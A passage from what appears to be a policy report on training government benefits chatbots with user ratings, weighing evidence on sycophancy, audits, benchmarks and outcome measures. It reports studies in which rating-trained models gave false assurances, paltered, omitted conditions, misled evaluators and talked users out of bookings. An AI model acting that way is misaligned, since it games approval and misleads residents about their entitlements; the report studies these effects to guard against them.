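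Users were still complaining about sycophancy months later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested the assistant by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, which it praised. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so their sample can't show how common the problem was, and it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

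Although others in the forum objected, some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted an assistant that affirmed them. Noshin and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to remove all such behavior. A government assistant can be kind to someone who has just lost a job without agreeing that they qualify for a payment, but a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the person liked the kindness or the agreement.

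### Simulated users and real residents

The booking experiment is the most worrying one for a government and the furthest from real use. The booking tool failed every time, so the model never got a good rating for truthfully reporting a success. A real application system would work most of the time, and most thumbs-ups would go to honest confirmations. The result with 2% of users suggests that a model can still learn a rare pattern, but in that experiment it had a clear sign of which users to treat differently.

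The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas Meta's real users gave hearts to one in a thousand replies. If users rated a government's assistant as rarely, it might learn bad behavior more slowly.

No one knows whether residents would rate honesty as poorly as the simulated users did. A language model playing a customer gave poor ratings to an assistant that admitted an error, but a person with a deadline might be grateful for the warning, especially if it came with a phone number. Williams and colleagues say only that some people might plausibly give such ratings. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. However, those evaluators were judging answers for a study and had no claim of their own at stake.

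Finally, the simulated conversations ended after one or two exchanges, so no user got as far as arriving at the theater and finding they had no ticket. Real residents eventually discover that a claim is missing, and some come back to complain. A developer could wait for these later, better-informed ratings and train on those. But a resident who was talked out of applying may never learn that they had reason to complain.

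## How would rating-driven training distort eligibility advice?

When a resident asks whether they qualify for a benefit, an assistant often has too little information to be sure. The resident may not have mentioned a partner's income, or the rule may depend on a date they don't remember. If a developer rewards the assistant both for being correct and for pleasing people, the weight given to each determines how likely someone must be to qualify before the assistant says yes.

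### A worked example

This example is an illustration and doesn't describe any real assistant. A resident asks whether they qualify, and given what they have said, the probability that they do is q. The assistant can answer only yes or no. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the developer combines that score with the chance of a good rating:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × chance of a good rating

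The weight on correctness, w, is between 0 and 1. Suppose a "no" gets a good rating with probability a, and a "yes" with probability a + g, where g is the favorability gap. A yes is correct with probability q and a no with probability 1 − q, so the average rewards are:

yes: w × q + (1 − w) × (a + g)

no: w × (1 − q) + (1 − w) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a:

advantage of yes = w × (2q − 1) + (1 − w) × g

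Saying yes earns more whenever this is above zero, which happens when:

q > 1/2 − g(1 − w) ÷ (2w)

If there is no gap, or ratings carry no weight, the threshold is 1/2, so the assistant says yes to anyone more likely than not to qualify. Any gap in favor of yes lowers the threshold.

The Scottish Government figures on fair treatment give a gap of g = 0.55. The threshold falls to 0.43 when w = 0.8 and to 0.225 when w = 0.5. It reaches zero when w = g ÷ (1 + g), or about 0.35. Below that weight, the assistant says yes to everyone, including people who clearly don't qualify.

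| Weight on correctness | Threshold with a 10-point gap | With a 30-point gap | With a 55-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.15 | Always yes |

The gap for an assistant is probably smaller than the Scottish one. If it were 10 points, the developer would have to put more than 90% of the weight on ratings before the assistant told everyone they were eligible.

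Suppose 1,000 residents each have a 30% chance of qualifying. An assistant trained only for correctness tells them all no, which is right for 700 and wrong for 300. With w = 0.5 and the Scottish gap, it tells them all yes, which is right for 300 and wrong for 700. Accuracy falls by 40 points while good ratings rise by 55, so the average reward goes up and the developer sees an improvement. The change does help the 300 people who qualify, since they are now told that they do.

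### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that residents can't tell whether an answer is right when they rate it. If they instead spotted half of all wrong answers and always rated those badly, the threshold would rise from 0.225 to 0.34, with w = 0.5 and the Scottish ratings (35% good after a no, 90% after a yes). If they spotted every error, it would be 0.42, still below 1/2 because a correct yes would please more people than a correct no.

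In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of a rating matters. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers about products, restaurants and online courses. When the customers rated the advice right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training but the advice became less useful. In the shopping task, the researchers scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on the price. The average score was below zero by the end, so on average the customers would have done better to buy nothing.

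In another version, customers saw some of the results of their purchase before they rated the advice. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together. The models and the task were the same, so the harm seems to have come largely from asking for ratings too early.

The example simplifies in other ways. It uses the same gap for every resident, rules out answers such as "it depends", and assumes that whoever scores correctness makes no mistakes. It also assumes that training always finds the answer with the highest reward, whereas real training only makes such answers more likely.

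It also treats a false yes and a false no as equally bad, which they rarely are. If only the cost of mistakes mattered, the best threshold would be:

cost of a false yes ÷ (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no)

If a wasted application costs someone $50 of their time and a missed benefit costs them $950, the threshold should be 0.05. A good adviser would encourage that person to apply even if they probably don't qualify, without telling them that they qualify. But if someone asks whether they can take on extra work and keep their benefit, a false yes could leave them in debt, so the threshold should probably be above 0.5. Ratings would lower the threshold in both cases, which could help the first person and harm the second.

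### False yeses in a simulated shop

Nobody has published an experiment that trains an assistant on ratings of benefits advice. The closest evidence on false yeses comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a second study by the same group. Liang, Hu and colleagues looked at what the trained shopping assistants told customers about a feature they wanted, such as an 8K screen. The customer could see only the price, while the assistant had a table of each product's features.

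| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b. Training on satisfaction made yes answers more common in all three cases, and false assurances were most common when the information was missing. A benefits assistant often lacks information because the resident hasn't given all the relevant facts.

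The researchers also used the model's answers to multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability it assigned to each claim being true. They concluded that training had mainly changed what the model asserted and had done less damage to its probability estimates. If so, giving an assistant better information about the rules wouldn't be enough to stop it from telling people they qualify when they don't.

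The experiment seems to have rewarded only satisfaction, which corresponds to w = 0. A government would surely give accuracy some weight, so these percentages are not a forecast for a real assistant. The models were also small by current standards, and the customers were simulated.

### True statements that mislead

An assistant can also please people without giving a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues had another model label four kinds of misleading language in the shopping conversations. After training, paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) increased by 57.8%, unsupported claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague qualifiers by 26.8%. On a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were only about 8% to 10%. People often disagreed about which answers deserved these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

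After training, paltering was linked to a loss for customers of 0.89 points on the scale from −1 to 1, up from 0.49 before, while vague qualifiers no longer had a clear effect. A benefits assistant might therefore do less harm by saying "you may be able to get support" than by correctly listing three conditions a person meets and leaving out the fourth. Vague encouragement could still waste the time of someone who takes it for a yes.

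Omissions already occur without any training on ratings. LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a question from a person with a £33,000 pension who asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The assistant began with a confident no, which was right only if the person's total taxable income was under £35,000. The reply mentioned that threshold further down, so someone with a small second income who read only the first line could wrongly conclude that they owed nothing.

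Ratings could make such an answer worse. The resident hoped to hear the opening "no", and the condition makes it less welcome. If replies without the condition got better ratings, training would tend to remove it. A correctness score wouldn't prevent this if the person assigning it checked only the first line or assumed the pension was the resident's only income.

The same pressure could lead an assistant to leave out duties, such as reporting a pay rise or repaying an overpayment. People asking what they can claim rarely ask about these duties, so they wouldn't notice the omission. This is conjecture, but it has some support. The shopping assistants misled customers by omission more often after training, and in the experiments by Williams and others, a model trained on ratings learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices.

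### When a no gets the better rating

Some people expect a no, or even hope for one. Someone who has just lost a job might write, "I have savings, so there's no point applying for food stamps, is there?" A no would confirm what they believe and spare them a long form. If a no got good ratings 20 percentage points more often than a yes, g would be −0.2, and with w = 0.5 the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The assistant would then say no to a person with a 55% chance of qualifying.

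Savings are a good example because the correct answer depends on where the person lives. Propel makes an app for people on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American benefit often called food stamps. Its *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes a test question in which someone with no income and $10,000 in the bank asks whether they can be eligible. The expected answer is no in Texas, where all applicants face an asset limit, and yes in California, where most don't. In Propel's early tests, some newer models failed the Texas question while older ones passed. Propel has since found large improvements on asset questions.

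The idea that ratings would produce more false noes of this kind is also conjecture. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, but didn't study eligibility questions. Once assistants submit applications, one trained on ratings might also talk people out of claims that need many documents or often fail, much as the booking assistant did with bookings.

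### How accurate is the advice already?

The damage from ratings also depends on how often assistants are already wrong or unsure. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city released in fall 2023 to explain its rules to business owners, was unreliable early on. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), in 2024 tests it told businesses that they could take a cut of employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

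The first three answers told the person asking that they could do something at the expense of workers, customers or tenants. Nothing suggests that ratings caused this, and reporters naturally pick the most striking errors. But a business owner who hoped for permission would have had no reason to give those answers a thumbs-down, and the tenants couldn't rate them.

The city added disclaimers, corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

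Current models do much better, but not well enough to rely on. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 models for the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit. They used a language model to write about 22,000 questions and answers from GOV.UK pages, then tested most of the models on about 7,400 questions and the rest on 500. The tested models had to answer from memory.

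The researchers split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. Their score combines the share of claims that the expected answer supports with the number of supported claims, capped at the number of facts in the expected answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. An average of 0.75 does not mean that a model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

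A typical answer scored higher than the average. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of its answers were very poor. The models declined to answer no more than 1.4% of the questions, so people who got the poor answers usually had no warning. When the researchers gave six of the models examples that led them to write less, five became less factual.

The scoring can also miss an omitted condition. If the expected answer contains ten facts, a model that makes ten supported claims gets a perfect score, even if two of those claims repeat the same fact and the model leaves out the condition that decides the case. The researchers found little repetition in a sample they checked, so this may not happen often.

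GOV.UK Chat, which looks up official pages, scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*. LITRG's tests on tax suggested accuracy below the official 90%, though they used far fewer questions. In one case, the assistant said that a person who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, but tax can be due because the rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value.

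The most recent American test, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), has 459 questions about SNAP and uses 230 of them for its published scores. Each question has about seven criteria validated by experts on the program, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. The best model scored 68.1% in the original June study, and by 12 October the leader, Claude Opus 5, had reached 76.9%. Another model grades the answers, and in a check it agreed with experts on only 80.6% of the criteria. It wrongly failed answers about twice as often as it wrongly passed them, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

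In June, the models averaged 56% on questions about reporting a change, such as a cut in working hours. They averaged 41.5% on overpayments and fraud, but that category had only six questions, and they averaged 74.2% on four questions that Vals AI classed as overpayment questions. There is therefore little basis yet for saying that models are especially bad at explaining debts.

Holding a conversation helped models far more than searching the web. On average, they met 28.2% of the criteria with neither, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with conversation and 58.4% with both. Some of the gain may have come from the simulated client, whose own follow-up questions drew out more information. But if the assistant asks about a missing income or a household member, q moves closer to 0 or 1, and a somewhat lower threshold then affects fewer people. Meta's experience suggests that training on thumbs-ups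 could discourage such questions.

Without pressure from ratings, models don't necessarily err toward saying yes. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Its seven mistakes were all wrong answers of no, and it got none of those cases right in ten more attempts at each.

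The researchers then wrote a new prompt telling the model to consider each exemption separately. False noes fell from seven to four, but 20 false yeses appeared, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Making a model slightly more likely to say yes could therefore correct some mistakes but cause many more. The three researchers work for Aethis, which has a competing rules engine, so they have an interest in showing that language models fail. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed, so an agency that measured its assistant's accuracy in March could have had quite different results a month later.

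### Who pays for a wrong answer

Wrongly telling a resident that they qualify for a new benefit wastes the resident's time and raises false hope, and the agency has to process an application that it will refuse. If the agency catches the mistake before paying, there is usually no further harm. Wrongly telling a resident that they can keep a benefit is more expensive, because the payments continue and the agency may later demand the money back.

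A resident who is wrongly told they're ineligible goes without the whole benefit for as long as they believe the answer. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* warns that someone with savings could give up before speaking to an eligibility worker. That person gets no refusal letter and has no decision to appeal. The agency spends less on benefits as a result, and its records don't show that anything went wrong.

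American states now have a financial reason to worry about some of these mistakes. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed*, each state's SNAP error rate for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 will determine how much it must contribute to food benefits in the first years of a new cost-sharing rule. The rate measures overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional. If an assistant wrongly told households that they needn't report a raise, the resulting overpayments could increase the state's bill. If it wrongly told people not to apply, the error rate wouldn't change, because it doesn't cover people who receive no benefits. The rule therefore gives states more reason to prevent advice that leads to overpayments than advice that keeps eligible people from applying.

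### Does wrong official advice give someone a right to payment?

In the United States, wrong advice from an official generally doesn't entitle someone to a benefit the law denies them. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job. Until 1982, this applied only if he reached the limit two years in a row, but Congress then reduced that to one year.

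In 1986, Richmond had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy employee relations specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, about $7,400 more than his recent average. The Office of Personnel Management, which ran the pension scheme, then stopped his payments for six months, and he lost $3,993.

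Richmond argued that the government should have to honor what its employee had told him. His argument relied on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. The majority based its decision on the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only if a law authorizes it. If an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had not approved.

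The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in a case that didn't involve paying out public money. It also noted that the law allowing people to sue the federal government for its employees' wrongdoing excludes claims of misrepresentation. Congress can still compensate people in Richmond's position. OPM has since cited the ruling in rejecting a claim that involved annual leave, explaining that reliance on mistaken official advice made no difference.

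Richmond got his advice from a person and a paper form, but the Court's reasoning doesn't depend on that and would presumably also apply to a wrong answer from America.gov about a federal benefit. If an assistant had told Richmond in 1986 that he could work the overtime, he would probably have given it a thumbs-up, and he would have lost the pension payments the following year.

The majority justices also worried that if the government had to pay for its mistakes, it might offer the public less free information. That is a serious argument, since most official advice is useful even if some of it is wrong, but it leaves the people who relied on the errors to bear the cost. Officials can also be more careful about mistakes than the law requires. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the city commissioner whose department worked on MyCity, mentioned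 a lawsuit over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government."

People in Britain who use GOV.UK Chat for tax questions are in a similar position. LITRG tells them that they remain responsible for following the tax rules, even though the government built the assistant, and that checking an answer can help them avoid penalties. It also advises them to screenshot the answers. A screenshot might help someone show that they made an honest mistake, but the person who gave a house to their sister could still owe the tax.

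## Which measures could replace or supplement ratings?

The person who gave a house to their sister could have rated the assistant's answer long before any tax bill arrived. To find out whether the answer was right, an agency has to check it against the rules or follow what happened next, and governments already do some of both.

The usefulness of such a measure depends on whether it captures correctness, how late it arrives, whom it misses, how people could game it, and how much personal data it needs. Gaming a measure means improving the score without improving the service.

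### Checking sampled answers

An audit is a check of sampled answers against the rules by someone other than the resident. The Government Digital Service (GDS) judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria:

- Groundedness: the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages that the search found.
- Relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly.
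- Factual accuracy: every fact matches GOV.UK.
- Factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details.
- Reliability: performance and answers are consistent.
- Reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

An answer can meet one criterion and fail another. If the search finds last year's benefit rates, an answer that repeats them is grounded but inaccurate. A reply about the heating payment that left out the £35,000 income limit would fail on completeness, even if residents preferred the shorter version. If evaluators didn't also track the answer rate, an assistant could raise its accuracy by declining every hard question.

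GDS aimed for each change to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. That is stricter than a weighted reward, which can increase even when accuracy falls, if approval rises enough.

The team tests changes automatically, using questions with known answers and a language model as judge. Specialists from GDS and other departments also read conversation logs, and live monitoring flags possible problems for people to review.

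GDS gives no costs for its expert reviews, so the prices here are invented. Suppose an expert takes 15 minutes per answer and costs £40 an hour, or £10 an answer. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 385 answers, or £3,850. Distinguishing a version that is 92% accurate from one that is 90% accurate takes about 3,200 answers from each, or £64,000, though fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Marking a million answers, the number of examples Meta used to train its reward model, would cost £10 million. An agency could afford to have experts test an assistant regularly, but probably not to have them mark every answer a developer might want for training.

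Automated judges are much cheaper, but mistakes like those in Vals AI's benefits test distort the score. An agency can correct for such mistakes if experts mark a sample of the same answers:

true accuracy = (share the judge passes − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here r is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If r is 85% and f is 40%, an assistant with 90% accuracy gets a score of 80.5%, and the formula converts that score back to 90%. The judge also makes improvements look smaller, since a 10-point rise in accuracy would raise the assistant's score by only 4.5 points.

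This correction stops working if a developer trains the model on the judge's scores. Training makes any answer the judge passes more common, including wrong ones, so f rises. Williams and others saw something similar when their judge stopped false booking confirmations and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Experts would have to keep marking new samples, and it would be safer to test the assistant with a judge that wasn't used in training.

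Because auditors sample from the logs, they can include people who never rate anything. But they see only what the resident typed. If someone never mentioned a second income, an answer can meet all six criteria and still be wrong for that person. An auditor who compares answers with published guidance will also miss errors in the guidance. The logs are sensitive because an account of an illness and a family dispute can identify someone even without a phone number or email address.

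### Questions with known answers

Inspectors can check the accuracy of answers by asking about cases whose facts they already know. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), did this at the IRS's walk-in centers during the 2025 filing season. Its staff made 91 unannounced visits to ask about a spouse's share of a joint refund, tax on the sale of a home, or a credit for college costs. They received full assistance on 61 visits, but the answer was wrong on 28 of those (46%), according to TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026).

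On the other 30 visits, the inspectors got an incomplete or inaccurate reply in a brief exchange, often at the front desk (19 visits), were turned away by a guard (9), or found the office unexpectedly closed (2). They left with a correct answer on 33 of the 91 visits. The IRS could truthfully report an accuracy of 36% if it counted all 91 visits, or 54% if it left out the 30 on which it never properly served the inspectors.

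Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were about the spouse's refund, so a different set of three questions could have produced a very different error rate. TIGTA also chose the centers partly based on where it had staff, and warns that the results don't represent all centers.

Even so, the inspectors found a problem the IRS could fix: employees didn't always use a required tool that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then generates the answer. The IRS's satisfaction survey was unlikely to reveal this. According to Bramwell's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (2026), the survey covers employees' professionalism and how promptly they saw the visitor, with space for comments. About 30% of visitors offered the survey in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year replied. Employees didn't give the inspectors a survey card on 19 of the 22 visits where they should have.

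To assess telephone advice, TIGTA listened to a random sample of 200 recordings from nearly 3.8 million calls to five IRS lines in early 2025 (*Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines*, 2026). The service was courteous in more than 96% of calls, but 52 calls fell below the required standard, mostly because of dropped calls or long holds. TIGTA found 14 instances of inaccurate information, which suggests an accuracy of about 93%, compared with 54% on the fully assisted walk-in visits.

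The phone staff weren't necessarily that much better. Many callers asked about their own accounts, such as a balance due or a refund, while the inspectors at the centers asked about tax law. Recordings of real calls are a good way to learn how often ordinary questions get wrong answers. Test questions are better for checking rare cases where a mistake would be expensive.

Reviewers also make mistakes. TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment of Service to Taxpayers* (2019) checked the IRS's own assessments of calls from 2018. According to *IRS taxpayer phone service, and agency reports on its effectiveness, fall short*, on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the IRS had misjudged eight calls, or 7.2%, apparently of the 111 calls about tax law. That is about the same as the share of calls with inaccurate information in the 2026 audit. The IRS had also calculated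 its headline level of service from only 30 of its 110 phone lines, and those 30 took 27% of the calls.

Test questions suit an assistant even better than a walk-in center, because an agency can use software to send it thousands overnight. The households in the questions can be fictional, so the agency needs no personal data. A tester can also leave out a partner's income to see whether the assistant asks about it. But the test covers only the questions somebody thought to write, probably in tidier language than residents use.

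A vendor that knows the test questions can tune the assistant to answer those and little else. GDS rules out fixes aimed at specific questions because GOV.UK Chat has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. A vendor whose payment depended on a test score would have less reason to avoid such fixes, so an outside body should write new questions for each round and keep them secret until the round is over.

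### What happened to the resident

An outcome measure records what later happened to the resident, such as a correct award, a refused claim or a debt. The approval rate would be a bad choice of reward for eligibility advice, though it is the most obvious outcome measure. It is the share of people who applied on the assistant's advice and received the benefit.

Suppose 1,000 residents ask about a benefit, and the agency decides every claim correctly. Of these residents, 400 have a 95% chance of qualifying and 600 have a 40% chance. The assistant can advise only the first group to apply, or everyone.

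| Whom the assistant advises to apply | Awards | Approval rate | Eligible people it advises not to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 near-certain cases | 380 | 95% | 240 |
| All 1,000 | 620 | 62% | 0 |

Training on the approval rate would favor the first policy, even though it would leave 240 people without the benefit. Using the costs from the earlier example ($50 for a wasted application and $950 for a missed benefit), that policy would cost residents $229,000, compared with $19,000 for advising everyone to apply. Rewarding the number of awards has the opposite fault, because it wouldn't penalize the assistant for sending people with no chance of approval through a long form.

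A better measure would count how often the assistant wrongly tells people they are eligible and how often it wrongly tells them they are not. To find people who didn't apply because they were wrongly told they were ineligible, the agency would have to contact a sample of residents who never applied and work out what they were entitled to.

The agency should also compare the advice with the correct decision, which may differ from the one its officials made. Suppose 60% of people with a certain health condition qualify for a benefit, but officials wrongly refuse a third of those, so only 40% receive it. An assistant rewarded for predicting officials' decisions would do best by telling everyone with the condition that they don't qualify. This would match 60% of the decisions but be wrong for the 60% who qualify. It would also make the officials' mistakes harder to find, because people discouraged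 from applying would have no decision to appeal.

Appeals correct some wrong decisions, but only for people who persist. In Scotland, a claimant first asks the agency to look at the decision again (a redetermination) and can then appeal to a tribunal. According to *ADP Data Report August 2026* (2026), which draws on the experience of advisers across Scotland, around two thirds of redetermination requests that followed a review of an adult disability award failed between February and April 2026. Many people then go through a long appeal. An agency that collected its outcome data straight after redetermination would count all the failed requests as correct decisions, including any that a tribunal later overturned.

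Debts can be just as hard to interpret. In an answer published in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions said it could recover all overpayments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and no longer tracked those caused by official error separately for administrative purposes. A debt record therefore wouldn't show whether the department made a mistake, the claimant forgot to report a pay rise, or an assistant told the claimant they didn't need to report it.

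DWP estimates official error by reviewing a sample of claims. Reviewers check whether each claimant was receiving the correct amount and, if not, whether the cause was fraud, claimant error or official error, according to DWP's *Background information and methodology note* on its fraud and error estimates. Its companion note on unfulfilled eligibility counts 13,043 reviewed claims in the 2025–26 financial year, about 0.05% of all claims for the benefits it measured. That may be enough for national estimates, but if one claimant in 50 had asked an assistant about their claim, the sample would include only about 260 of them.

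Scotland has begun similar work on its adult disability benefit. Social Security Scotland's *Official Error in Adult Disability Payment between January and March 2025*, a pilot review published in 2026, estimates the value of overpayments and underpayments caused by official error. The agency had already done this for a benefit for families with children. *Official Error in Scottish Child Payment* describes a desk review of randomly selected cases from 2023, and the agency's later statistics for May to October 2024 use a random sample of 1,400 cases in payment.

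A sample of cases being paid leaves out everyone the agency wrongly refused. Disability awards are also harder to review than payments for children, since two careful officials can read the same medical evidence differently. Even so, such a review is a better measure of correct decisions than an approval rate.

Correctness is also worth measuring separately from satisfaction. The National Audit Office's *DWP customer service* reports that the department tracks satisfaction, payment accuracy and timeliness separately. Satisfaction peaked at 88% in 2020–21, which DWP attributes to customers welcoming simpler processes during the pandemic. The department had also relaxed some controls to cope with a surge in claims, and accepted that fraud and error would rise. It later restored the controls, but in 2023–24 overpayments were still an estimated 3.7% of benefit spending, up from 2.4% in 2019–20.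 Paying people quickly in an emergency may well have been worth some errors, but a manager who looked only at satisfaction wouldn't have known there was a trade-off.

To connect any of these records to advice, the agency has to know who asked the assistant what. Many people would ask less freely if they knew a benefits office could look up their questions. The agency could link records only for volunteers, but they may differ from everyone else. It would also need a comparison group, because people who ask for advice before claiming may already be better organized. Randomly assigning residents to two versions of the assistant solves that problem, as long as the agency follows everyone in each group, including those who never apply. But by the time a tribunal has ruled on the last appeals, the agency may have replaced both versions.

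### Asking again after the consequences

Residents can give a better-informed rating once they have seen what the advice led to. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings made shopping advice worse. They developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which bases ratings on simulated consequences so that no one has to wait for real ones.

A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television really has the 8K screen the customer wanted. Knowing the result, the customer compares two conversations and picks the one with better service. The researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 of these choices for each task.

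An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects, and an assistant can raise those expectations by overselling. In the simulation, the result doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an imperfect simulation gives the assistant no reason to mislead people.

They tested the method with 200 people, who shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service right after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements and were allowed to return it. Afterward, everyone gave a second rating.

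| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who compared the chatbots on the first rating alone would have found almost no difference between them and might have kept the worse one. But the participants were shopping for products to meet requirements set by the researchers, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

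Participants who bought nothing received no further information, and people who never apply for a benefit similarly don't learn what they would have received. A simulation could fill this gap by calculating what the household should have received. But an agency that can calculate this reliably could also score the assistant's answers directly. Ratings would then mainly show how people weigh a wasted application against a missed payment.

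Real residents could give a second rating after the agency decides their claim. The favorability gap would then be a serious problem, because people who were refused might blame an assistant that had correctly told them their case was uncertain. In the shopping experiment, a bad result usually meant the advice had been bad, but a claim can also be refused because the official made a mistake or a reasonable attempt failed. An assistant trained on these later ratings might learn to discourage uncertain claims, much as it would if the reward were the approval rate.

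### Predicting slow results from early signs

Technology companies often can't wait for long-term results either. Susan Athey and other economists proposed combining several short-term measurements into a surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines this index as a prediction of the long-run outcome, based on short-term measurements and other information about the people involved.

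An agency would start with past records that include both the early signs and the final outcome, and use them to estimate how well the signs predict it. It would then compare two versions of the assistant, record the early signs for each, and calculate the outcomes they predict. In an invented example, past records give this formula for the chance that a resident has a correct award a year later:

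index = 0.05 + 0.30 × (started a claim) + 0.40 × (sent evidence)

Each item in brackets is 1 if the resident did it within a month and 0 otherwise. With version A, 40% of residents start a claim and 20% send evidence, so the average index is 0.25. With version B, 50% start a claim and 22% send evidence, so the average is 0.288. The agency would predict 3.8 more correct awards per 100 residents with version B, 11 months before it could count them.

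*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, nothing unmeasured can influence both which version people receive and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. Second, the version can affect the outcome only through the early signs. Third, the link between the signs and the outcome must be the same in the new comparison as in the past records.

A rating-driven assistant could easily break the second assumption. More people starting a claim accounts for 3 points of the predicted 3.8-point gain. If version B achieved this increase by telling people too readily that they were eligible, few of the extra claimants would qualify, and most of the gain would never appear. The index would also fail to capture the harm if version B stopped mentioning the duty to report a pay rise, because the resulting debt would have no early sign. The third assumption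 could fail if the government changed the eligibility rules.

Even if the early signs carry the whole effect, past records may still exaggerate how much starting a claim helps, because people with a helpful relative may be more likely both to start one and to succeed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this lead to overestimates of the long-term effect. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early signs but makes the final outcome worse.

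The method has worked fairly well in business. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 live comparisons at Netflix to check predictions from 14 days of data against results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that proved beneficial by day 63, the index identified only 79% in one analysis and 65% in another, so an agency that relied on it would miss some real improvements.

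*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the index against a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. But targeting customers by their revenue over the first one to six months brought no detectable improvement over what the company was already doing. Early signs helped predict the long-term result but were poor goals in themselves, and the same could be true of thumbs-up ratings.

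Revenue is easier to predict than a correct benefit decision, because the company knows exactly how much each customer paid. If an agency's records contain wrongful refusals, the index will learn to predict those too.

### How states lowered their error rates

Official measures are open to gaming as well. In the American food assistance program, SNAP, each state reviews a random sample of households and works out what each should have received. The payment error rate is:

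payment error rate = total overpayments and underpayments ÷ total benefits paid

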